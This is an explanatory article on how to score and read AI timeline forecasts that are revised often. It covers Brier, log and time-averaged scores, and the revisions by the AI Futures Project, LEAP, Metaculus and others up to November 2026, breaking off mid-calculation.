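# How to score and use AI forecasts that are revised constantly

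## What a forecast revision is and how a single forecast is scored

Officials, investors and the heads of AI laboratories use AI forecasts, which are estimates of what artificial intelligence will be able to do and when. New forecasts used to come slowly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), for example, reports on surveys of AI researchers from 2016, 2022 and 2023. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel, known as LEAP, that now gathers forecasts every month. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, plans to update its dates each quarter. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, users can change a probability at any time.

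A revision, or update, is a change in a published forecast of the same quantity or event. A forecast may be revised because the forecaster has learned something or because the earlier number rested on a mistake. Some apparent revisions aren't revisions, because the old and new numbers describe different things. A reader who sees only the headline figures cannot tell these cases apart.

### Three forms of forecast

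The simplest forecast gives the probability that an event will happen by a certain date. For example, in 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Such a question ends at its resolution, when someone determines the outcome under the question's stated rules.

Other forecasts spread probability over every possible arrival date. For example, a forecaster at the end of 2026 might give a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 18% in 2028, 14% in 2029 and 12% in 2030, with the remaining 36% spread thinly over later years and "never". The mode, or most likely year, is 2027. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, is in late 2029. Similarly, the 10% quantile is the date by which the chance reaches 10%, here the middle of 2027. The forecaster can consistently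 call 2027 the most likely year and think the milestone will probably come later.

In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) objected that The Guardian and others had compared the group's old modal year with a newer figure of a different kind, the date its model produces when every input is set to its median. That date can differ noticeably from the median of the model's simulations, so two "median" figures from the same model may not match.

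The wording of a question changes the answer, even though a distribution over dates and a set of probabilities by given dates in principle contain the same information. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the probability of a milestone by certain years, and the other half for the years at which its probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that outperform humans at every task, the 50% point was 34 years away with the first wording and 17 years away with the second. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, so the published median also depends somewhat on the choice of curve. If a survey changed its wording between rounds, it could show a large revision even though nobody had changed their mind.

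The third form predicts a value, such as a benchmark score on a given date. LEAP has asked what accuracy the best model will reach on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, and how long METR's time horizon will be at the end of 2026. METR is a research organisation, and its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a set success rate. These forecasts resolve soon and often, so they are far easier to score than forecasts of when a distant milestone will arrive.

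### What "AGI" refers to

Many published dates are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term forecasters use for quite different events. The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term in favour of narrower milestones, such as the Automated Coder (AC). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes an AC as an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company, if it had to give up one or the other, would keep the AI and lay off its human software engineers. *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the model behind the forecasts, gives a more exact definition. An AC placed in the present day, using at most 5% of the company's computing power, would do as much coding on its own as the human coders would do without any AI.

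The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is a later milestone, at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI. The system must qualify as an AC and must also choose experiments and learn from them as well as a staff whose members are all as good as the company's top researcher. Neither milestone requires the AI to be useful as a lawyer or an accountant. When the group uses "AGI" in its charts, it means a further milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

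The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives LEAP's definition of AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same article describes the milestone as the first year a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which requires a higher level of skill but sets no cost limit.

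The panel's question resolves when more than half of the panellists agree that AGI exists, so respondents are forecasting a future vote. The experts' median year of 2050 assumes that the vote goes that way before 2100, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out a condition. The median expert gave that condition an 80% chance. Multiplying this by the 50% chance that a median year implies gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, although medians taken across many people do not combine exactly.

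Even definitions that mean nearly the same thing can produce very different dates. The survey by Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The 50% dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. People who share both a definition and the same data still disagree substantially, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and its authors checked.

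### Scoring one forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The oldest rule in wide use comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950) proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanting a measure that would not tempt forecasters to "play the system". For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not.

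Brier's own formula adds the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice these values. On that scale, the ten rain forecasts in the paper scored 0.19. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. A score means little until you compare it with what a forecaster without skill would have scored on the same questions.

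The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Higher is better, and a perfect forecast scores 0. The 80% forecaster gets ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not. (Writers differ on the sign, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) points out, so it pays to check which direction a given league table runs.)

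Both rules are proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a plausible rule that is not proper, which awards the probability placed on the correct outcome. Under that rule, someone who thinks a fair die has a one-in-six chance of showing a six expects 0.72 points for reporting that chance, but 0.80 for exaggerating their confidence and reporting 5%.

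To see why the Brier score does not, let the true chance be q and the stated probability p. With chance q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)². With chance 1 − q it does not, and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which multiplies out to p² − 2pq + q, and that is the same as

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term. It is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the honest report gives the lowest expected score. If the true chance is 70%, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.21 and saying 90% gives 0.25. The second term, q(1 − q), comes from the event's own uncertainty. It is largest when q is 50%, so even a flawless forecaster scores worse on average on open questions than on nearly settled ones.

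The two rules treat extreme forecasts differently. Suppose one person gave an AI milestone a 1% chance, another gave it 0.1%, and it happened. Their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.998, almost the same. Their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and a forecaster who had said 0% would score minus infinity. Anyone who thinks dismissing a real possibility is the worst mistake in AI forecasting has a reason to prefer the log score. A reason to prefer the Brier score is that one overconfident forecast cannot ruin a long, otherwise good record.

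For a distribution over dates, the log score uses the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the date when the event occurs. Metaculus adds a small constant height to every curve so that nobody's score falls without limit. An alternative, the continuous ranked probability score, treats the distribution as a series of yes-or-no forecasts ("will it have happened by this date?") and adds up their Brier scores across all dates. This score gives credit for near misses, and a forecaster who is certain of one date scores the number of years by which they were wrong.

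Single-number predictions need more care because the best number to report depends on the penalty. The median is best when the penalty is the size of the miss, the mean when it is the square of the miss, and the mode when only exact hits count. Anyone who marks a modal year "wrong" because the event did not happen that year is applying the last rule, usually without having said so.

A proper scoring rule favors honest forecasts only on average. On any one question, a reckless forecaster who said 99% may outscore a careful one who said 80%, and Metaculus warns that scores become informative only over many questions. This is a problem for scoring forecasts of AGI's arrival, because that event will happen at most once.

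### Why forecasts change

New evidence is the most familiar cause of a revision. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates earlier, partly because METR had measured the time horizons of several new models.

Forecasts also change as time passes, even without news. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. The question can resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only at the deadline. If the chance is 50% with four years left, and the risk is steady, the forecast should fall to 29% after two years without a landing. Forecast dates shift in the same way. If 2027 ends without the invented forecaster's milestone, the 20% on that year falls to zero and the other probabilities rise in proportion so that they total 100%. The median then moves from late 2029 to the second half of 2030 and the mode from 2027 to 2028,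 a revision the forecaster could have worked out a year in advance.

Sometimes the forecaster changes the model, meaning the equations and assumptions that turn evidence into a date. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote of their December 2025 model that better modelling had changed their views more than new evidence had. The earlier version left out diminishing returns to software research and had a bug in its calculation of how much AI was speeding up that research.

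Finally, the definition or the condition may change. The AI Futures Project's earlier headline milestone was the superhuman coder, which in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* had to do coding tasks at 30 times the speed of the company's best engineer. Its replacement, the AC, has a weaker efficiency requirement. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues also settled that their dates assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Until then, their documents had implied that the dates allowed for such delays, while some of the authors were explicitly assuming none.

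When new evidence arrives or time passes, the forecaster keeps one set of probabilities for the event and updates it on what has since become known. Probability theory requires only these revisions to satisfy the martingale property, meaning that today's probability equals the average of the probabilities the forecaster expects to hold later. A new model changes the reasoning about the same event, so the old number was a miscalculation and the world need not have changed. A new definition or condition changes the event itself, so the old and new numbers should not share a line on a chart. A forecast from a discarded model still counts toward its author's score because the same outcome will settle it, but a redefined milestone has to start again as a separate question.

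Real revisions seldom have a single cause. The April 2026 update combined the new measurements with a new version of METR's test, faster assumed growth and, for one author, a lower skill threshold for an AC. Forecasters can also allow for model errors before finding them. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, had set a personal median later than the earlier model's output for this reason. When the errors were found, Lifland's median already included part of the correction.

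### One outcome, many forecasts

The Brier and log scores each apply to one forecast and one outcome, but someone who revises makes many forecasts of the same outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance on 1 January, 60% on 1 May and 90% on 1 September, and it happens on 31 December. The three Brier scores are 0.49, 0.16 and 0.01. Each forecast may have been an honest and sensible reading of the evidence at the time, and the last was the easiest to get right because the least doubt remained. Neither rule specifies which of these scores to use as the forecaster's overall score, or how to combine them.

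One way to score a revised forecast is to average its score over all the time the question was open, which here gives 0.22. Another is to credit each revision with the amount by which it improved the score, which gives 0.33 for the May revision and 0.15 for the September one. A third is to score only the forecasts that stood on dates the organisers fixed in advance. With 1 July as the only date, the forecaster scores 0.16.

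## How AI forecasts have been revised, 2020 to November 2026

The choice between these methods matters most when forecasts change a lot, as AI forecasts have. Between 2020 and the end of 2023, published dates for AGI moved decades earlier. Several well-known forecasters then moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Some of these revisions came from new evidence, and others from the passing of time, corrections to models or changes in what was being forecast.

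### Kokotajlo and Lifland up to 2025

The most detailed personal records are those of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, and his colleague Eli Lifland. In January 2026, Lifland and colleagues reconstructed both forecasters' median dates for AGI from old posts and survey answers.

Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018, about 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. Part of the twenty-year revision during 2020 may be a change of definition. In early 2020 Kokotajlo gave a 40% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, and the 2050 median is a later guess at what that implied. In November Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the "point of no return", when people lose the ability to change the outcome, would come by 2030. That point could come before AI matches people at everything. The median changed less after that. It was 2029 in August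 2021, moved to 2027 when Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in late 2022, and stayed there until January 2025.

Lifland's forecast started much later, at 2060 in 2021, and moved to 2050 in July 2022 after Lifland had badly underestimated AI progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. The median was 2038 by January 2024, 2035 by the middle of that year and 2032 by December. Lifland keeps unusually good records but no longer remembers exactly why the median moved to 2038 and then to 2035, though one reason for the mid-2024 change was probably spending a lot of time around people who expected AGI sooner.

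In February 2025 Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028. He mainly credited an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who estimated when AIs would master a benchmark and then added time for the gaps between the benchmark and real work. *AI 2027* came out that April and showed AI companies automating their own research during 2027, though Kokotajlo, its lead author, already expected this to happen a year later. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the co-authors, explains that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because changing the scenario would have been annoying. The post suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast outcome. Lifland's median for AGI was then 2031.

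Both forecasters pushed their dates back over the rest of the year. Kokotajlo moved to the end of 2029 in August, after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. By November Kokotajlo's date was "around 2030", and Kokotajlo said things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland moved to 2033 in July, after corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down, and then to 2035 in November, based on early results from a replacement model.

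### The December 2025 model

The replacement was the AI Futures Model. It starts from METR's time horizon, extends the trend, and finds the date when the horizon reaches the estimated length an Automated Coder (AC) needs. It then adjusts that date because growth in computing power and research staff may slow, and because AIs may speed up the research that produces their successors. It also allows for the trend being faster than exponential, since an AI that beat humans at tasks of every length would have no finite time horizon.

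With median inputs, the old model's date for the superhuman coder was 2027 or 2028, and the new model's was 2032. Kokotajlo and colleagues described this as a shift of roughly 3 to 5 years for full coding automation. Most of the shift came from a lower estimate of how much AIs would speed up AI research before full automation.

A chart of the model's output would jump by several years in December 2025, but the forecasters' own estimates hardly changed. Kokotajlo's AGI median went from "around 2030" in November to December 2030 in January, and Lifland's stayed at about 2035. Lifland had already allowed for the model's early results. Kokotajlo's intuition was still that an AC was no more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model.

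The older Full Takeoff Model, by Tom Davidson, is a clearer example of a forecast revised because of new evidence. It predicted AGI in 2040 when Davidson built it. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and Kokotajlo and colleagues report that the same model predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s when run with newer data.

### April and August 2026

In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an AC moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave four reasons:

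- They switched to version 1.1 of METR's time horizon test.
- They added results for new models: Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- They shortened their estimate of how long the time horizon currently takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
- Kokotajlo, impressed by Opus 4.6, cut the time horizon that an AC would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one.

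The results for new models are ordinary evidence, and the new test changed how such evidence is produced. Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because he thought a system with a shorter time horizon could now qualify as an AC. This was a judgement about an input to the forecasting model, and the definition of an AC stayed the same.

A rough calculation suggests how much the judgement was worth. Growing from a one-year horizon to a three-year one takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. At four months per doubling, that is a little over six months, out of a total revision of about a year and a half. (The model's trend can speed up as it goes, so the effect inside the model was probably smaller.)

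Evidence from outside the model supported the same conclusion. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. Progress also seemed to be about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which would mean an AC arriving in 2028.

The August update added two more methods of forecasting when an AC will arrive, because nobody knows what time horizon an AC needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. One of the new methods extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2x, that an AC corresponds to 20x, and that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which would put the AC's arrival in May 2028, counting from August 2026.

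The doubling time in this calculation is uncertain. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested that uplift had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, a doubling time of about two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the model behind the second survey was above the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

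The other new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue until it reaches a level the authors associate with an AC. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because each author chose the inputs for all three methods. The authors acknowledged that they might have subconsciously chosen inputs that favoured their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing.

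Kokotajlo's median for AC became November 2027 and Lifland's became January 2030. Brendan Halstead, giving personal forecasts for the first time, gave a median of January 2029. Lifland and colleagues described their timelines as only slightly shorter, and the uncertainty was still huge. Lifland gave a 10% chance that an AC would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

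The August dates explicitly assume no deliberate slowdown, which the April dates had left unclear, so the two sets are not exactly comparable.

### November 2026

The group revised its forecasts again on 10 November, less than three months later. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. In August, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

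All the authors now thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, who had forecast the earliest dates, had previously given a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029. The authors also gave a 35–65% chance that AIs able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

They tried several methods. Extending recent progress in research taste (the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them) in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains that staff reported gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how far it had automated its research tasks gave late 2027.

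Among the AI Futures Model's simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, the median SAR date was February 2027. Keeping only the runs that also had a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026 made the dates later, because matching both figures implied slower growth than most of the first set had shown.

Filtering a model's runs this way updates the forecast on new evidence without changing the model. But a model that gave the evidence a probability of less than 4% may be wrong in a way that also affects the remaining runs. The authors looked for the fault and reached no strong conclusion. They also warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors. The new evidence was itself an estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration anywhere between 1.3-fold and threefold.

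Between August and November, Kokotajlo's date for a SAR came forward by about a year or more. This change is easy to miss because the headline dates were for different milestones. The August date was for an AC, which Kokotajlo expected in November 2027, while the November date was for a SAR, a harder milestone, which he expected in 2027.

Some observers thought the group had gone too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz also argued that many people revising in November were making revisions they should have made earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace, so on this view METR's report should have been less of a surprise.

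### Metaculus' two AGI questions

Metaculus has two long-running questions about when AGI will arrive. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, requires a single system that can, among other things, answer the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance test) from an image and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The harder one, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), also requires robotic skills.

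The easier question used to be titled "first artificial general intelligence", without the word "weakly", so an old headline about Metaculus and AGI may refer to either question. A commenter on the forum post *6 year decrease of Metaculus AGI prediction* warned that a system could meet the easier question's criteria and still be unable to automate all human work.

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the community prediction for the easier question as 2050 in early 2020, October 2042 in 2022 and January 2026 about a year later. Another commenter on the forum post noted that this prediction had fallen to a low of 2032 in August 2020 and risen to 2047 by October 2021, but could only guess why. While the easier question's date moved from 2042 to 2026, the harder question's moved from mid-2057 to October 2031, according to The Decoder, which thought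 recent advances in language models were the likely cause.

Most of this drop happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the release can't be the main cause. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* records that on 31 October 2022 the median was already 2028 for the easier question and 2040 for the harder one.

Since 2023 the date on the easier question has mostly moved later. On Metaculus it was 11 December 2026 around the end of 2024 and 3 September 2027 by the middle of 2026. The passing of time explains this better than a loss of confidence in AI progress. Around the end of 2024, the community gave a 25% chance of arrival by September 2025, 50% by December 2026 and 75% by October 2029. If you remove the probability on dates that had passed by mid 2026, and spread the rest evenly between those published points, the median moves to about early 2029. The actual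 median was roughly a year and a half earlier, so forecasters must have become more optimistic about the speed of progress even though the published date moved nine months later, unless the change came from new people joining.

The community prediction for the harder question moved back and forth. It was 1 January 2032 around the end of 2024, April 2030 early in 2025, and September 2032 in a copy of the page that Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, saved in March 2026. By mid 2026 it was 8 November 2030. The AI Futures Project's forecast also moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, but the community prediction is published without reasons.

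The median also leaves out much of what changed. Between the end of 2024 and mid 2026 it moved little more than a year earlier, but the date by which the community gave a 75% chance of arrival moved from April 2043 to October 2036, as forecasters largely stopped expecting a long wait.

The number of forecasters on the harder question grew from 1,437 around the end of 2024 to about 1,900 by mid 2026. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* points out that a combined forecast can move because different people are forecasting, even if no individual has changed their mind.

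### Expert panels and surveys

LEAP avoids this problem by asking the same people the same question. In mid-2025 the panel forecast AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade", electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Panellists spread their probability across the levels, and the Forecasting Research Institute calculated each person's average. It repeated the question in April and May 2026.

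Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, which is equivalent to moving a fifth of the probability up one level. The mean for superforecasters, who have excellent records on other forecasting questions, rose by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. Of all participants, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

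The level that respondents rated most likely changed more visibly. The share of experts whose top choice was "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%, and among superforecasters it replaced "technology of the decade" as the most common choice. The same people answered identically worded questions, so these are real revisions, but the averages don't show how much of the change came from new evidence rather than from rethinking.

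LEAP's AGI medians, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, have no earlier round to compare with. Superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave AGI a chance of about 21% by 2050, but the difference between that forecast and LEAP's is not a revision, because the two questions had different criteria. The tournament's question depended on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed, while LEAP's depends on a vote of its own panel.

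The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers about their forecasts. The wording has stayed largely the same, but the respondents change each time. In the earliest survey, the median forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2061, according to Longterm Wiki. Six years later, in the 2022 survey, the date was still about 2060. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were then released, and Grace and colleagues found that by the 2023 survey the date had come forward 13 years, to 2047. The date for automating every occupation came forward 48 years between the same two surveys, from 2164 to 2116.

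### What the companies have forecast

Anthropic has made the most definite forecast of any AI company. In March 2025 it told the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Jack Clark, a co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view.

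Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 is easier to judge because its date has stayed fixed, but the company gave no clear probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that some of the company's statements ("we expect") suggest more than 50%, while others ("could") suggest less. Redwood took the forecast to mean about 50%. It proposed counting the forecast as clearly wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AIs were obviously unable to automate AI research, other scientific work that people can do remotely, or most remote white-collar jobs. Redwood put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%.

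Redwood also worked backwards from the assumption that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027. On that path, research engineers at AI companies should be working about 1.8 times as fast in March 2026, almost three times as fast in June and five times as fast in September. Estimates differ on whether events have kept to this path. Anthropic's staff reported an average coding speedup of 4x in April 2026, which is ahead of it, while Kokotajlo estimated 2x in August, which is well behind.

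Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also made shorter-range forecasts. He expected AI to be writing 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025, and said it might be writing essentially all of it by about March 2026. Redwood thought the 90% forecast had not come true, though it called the situation somewhat complicated.

OpenAI's dates have been similarly early. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues described Anthropic's and OpenAI's forecasts as the most extreme of the companies', with years such as 2027 and 2028. Shane Legg, a founder of Google DeepMind, predicted in about 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. Company leaders have an interest in making their technology sound imminent, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that they had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18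 months, while most other forecasters had underestimated progress.

### The main revisions and their causes

Dates in the table are medians unless it gives another measure. "Unstated" means that the forecasters published no reason.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date of revision | Old value | New value | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AGI | February 2025 | 2027 | 2028 | Mainly model |
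| Kokotajlo | AGI | April to November 2025 | 2028 | Around 2030 | Evidence |
| Lifland | AGI | April to November 2025 | 2031 | 2035 | Mainly model, some evidence |
| AI Futures Project's model, median inputs | Superhuman coder | December 2025 | 2027 or 2028 | 2032 | Mainly model |
| Kokotajlo | AC | April 2026 | Late 2029 | Mid 2028 | Evidence and model inputs |
| Lifland | AC | April 2026 | Early 2032 | Mid 2030 | Evidence and model inputs |
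| Kokotajlo | AC | August 2026 | Mid 2028 | November 2027 | Model and evidence; condition clarified |
| Lifland | AC | August 2026 | Mid 2030 | January 2030 | Model and evidence; condition clarified |
| Kokotajlo | SAR | November 2026 | 50% before 2029 | Probably in 2027 | Evidence |
| LEAP experts | Mean impact level by 2040 | Spring 2026 | 7.86 | 8.06 | Evidence or rethinking |
| LEAP superforecasters | Mean impact level by 2040 | Spring 2026 | 7.50 | 7.89 | Evidence or rethinking |
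| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | 2022 to 2023 | October 2042 | January 2026 | Probably evidence |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | End of 2024 to mid 2026 | December 2026 | September 2027 | Time, partly offset by evidence or new forecasters |
| Metaculus | General AI | 2022 to 2023 | Mid-2057 | October 2031 | Probably evidence |
| Metaculus | General AI | Early 2025 to March 2026 | April 2030 | September 2032 | Unstated |
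| Metaculus | General AI | March to mid 2026 | September 2032 | November 2030 | Unstated |
| AI Impacts surveys | AI better at every task | 2022 to 2023 | About 2060 | 2047 | Probably evidence; different respondents |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI | Reaffirmed September 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Unchanged | No revision |

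## The case for counting every day's forecast

Between March and the middle of 2026, the Metaculus community's predicted date for the first general AI system moved almost two years earlier. An official who looked it up would have used the date showing that day and could not have known it was about to change. People may consult a forecast at any moment, so on this view a score should cover its accuracy at every moment.

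Metaculus chose a time-averaged score, the mean of a forecaster's score over all the time a question was open, because this gives people a reason to keep their forecasts current. It had also considered scoring one forecast per person, which it decided works well when everyone predicts at the same time. The Good Judgment Project, the research team that won a forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA from 2011 to 2015, also averaged scores over days. So does Good Judgment Open, the public website that grew out of it.

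A time-averaged score also rewards being right early, because someone who finds the right answer sooner gets credit for it on more days. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* uses Good Judgment's motto, "See the Future Sooner", to define a good forecast as one that is accurate and comes earlier than other good forecasts. Predicting an industry's annual sales to within 1% is a greater achievement a year before the figures come out than five days before.

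### How the platforms calculate their scores

Metaculus has two main scores, both built on the log score. The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance. If the event in a yes-or-no question happens, the score is

100 × (log₂ p + 1)

where p is the probability the forecaster gave it. If the event does not happen, 1 − p replaces p. A forecast of 50% scores 0 either way, and certainty in the right answer would score 100. A forecast of 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it does not. Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst possible score is −897. As of November 2023, the average on yes-or-no questions was +13.

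A forecaster's Peer score on a question is the average difference between their log score and every other forecaster's, multiplied by 100. The Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so a hard question does not lower everyone's score.

Each formula gives the score at one moment. Metaculus averages these scores over the time from the question's opening to its planned closing date. A forecast stands until its author changes it, and the score is 0 for any time before the first forecast. Coverage is the share of the question's open time during which a forecaster had a forecast standing. Metaculus used to multiply tournament results by coverage to encourage early forecasts. Since March 2024 it has ranked tournament competitors by the sum of their Peer scores, so those with low coverage lose only the points they could have earned in the missing time.

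Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a similar method using Brier's original 0-to-2 scale. The site calculates a Brier score for each day that a forecaster had a forecast standing, then averages the daily scores. Days before the first forecast don't count, so someone who starts late can get an excellent average. For its leaderboards, the site therefore subtracts the crowd's median score over the same days and multiplies the difference by the forecaster's participation rate, its term for coverage.

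The original tournament treated late starters differently, filling in their missing days with the average score of the other forecasters on that question (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020, *Small steps to accuracy*). People therefore gained from joining early only if they expected to beat that average.

### An example with three forecasters

Suppose a question is open for 100 days and then resolves "yes". Forecaster A gives 30% for the first 50 days and 80% after that. Forecaster B gives 50% throughout. Forecaster C gives no forecast until day 50 and then gives 80%.

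| Forecaster | First 50 days | Last 50 days | Baseline score | Peer score | Average daily Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 80% | −3 | −14 | 0.53 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0 | +2 | 0.50 |
| C | None | 80% | +34 | +12 | 0.08 |

A's Baseline score is −74 during the first half and +68 during the second, which averages to −3. C gets 0 and then +68, which averages to 34. (The Peer scores compare the forecasts standing at each moment.)

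The rule rewards forecasters for being on the right side longer. If A had moved to 80% on day 25 instead of day 50, A's Baseline score would have been +32.

The average doesn't show how each forecaster's predictions changed over time. A's score is about what someone would get by forecasting 49% on all 100 days, yet by the end A's forecast was much better than that. A and C also had identical forecasts from day 50 onwards. An official who needed a forecast on day 20 could have used A's, while C had not given one yet, but C still finished 37 points ahead of A.

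C did better on this question by staying silent, but staying silent would not be a good general policy. If 30% was the right reading of the early evidence, A could expect 0.3 × (−74) + 0.7 × 49, or about +12, for the first half, while C could expect 0. An honest forecaster with well-founded probabilities never expects a negative Baseline score, but forecasters who know less than the others can expect to lose Peer points by taking part.

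A single average also mixes hard early days with easy late ones. According to a comment under *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, the community's Brier score across all times was 0.126, on the 0-to-1 scale, for questions resolved by March 2023. According to the same comment, the website's track record page showed scores at the moment of resolution by default, and these were better. Anyone comparing two platforms' records needs to check which figure each one reports.

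### When a question closes early

Many AI questions ask whether something will happen by a deadline, and they close as soon as it does. This creates a flaw in the simplest kind of time-averaging.

Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening on each of two days, and the question closes when it happens. The chance that it happens at all is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%, so the honest forecast is 36% on the first day and, if the event hasn't happened yet, 20% on the second.

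Now suppose the platform averages over the days the question was actually open. There is a 20% chance that the event happens on the first day, in which case the first day's forecast p makes up the whole score. There is a 16% chance that it happens on the second day and a 64% chance that it never happens. In both of those cases, the first day makes up only half the score. The part of the expected Brier score that depends on p is

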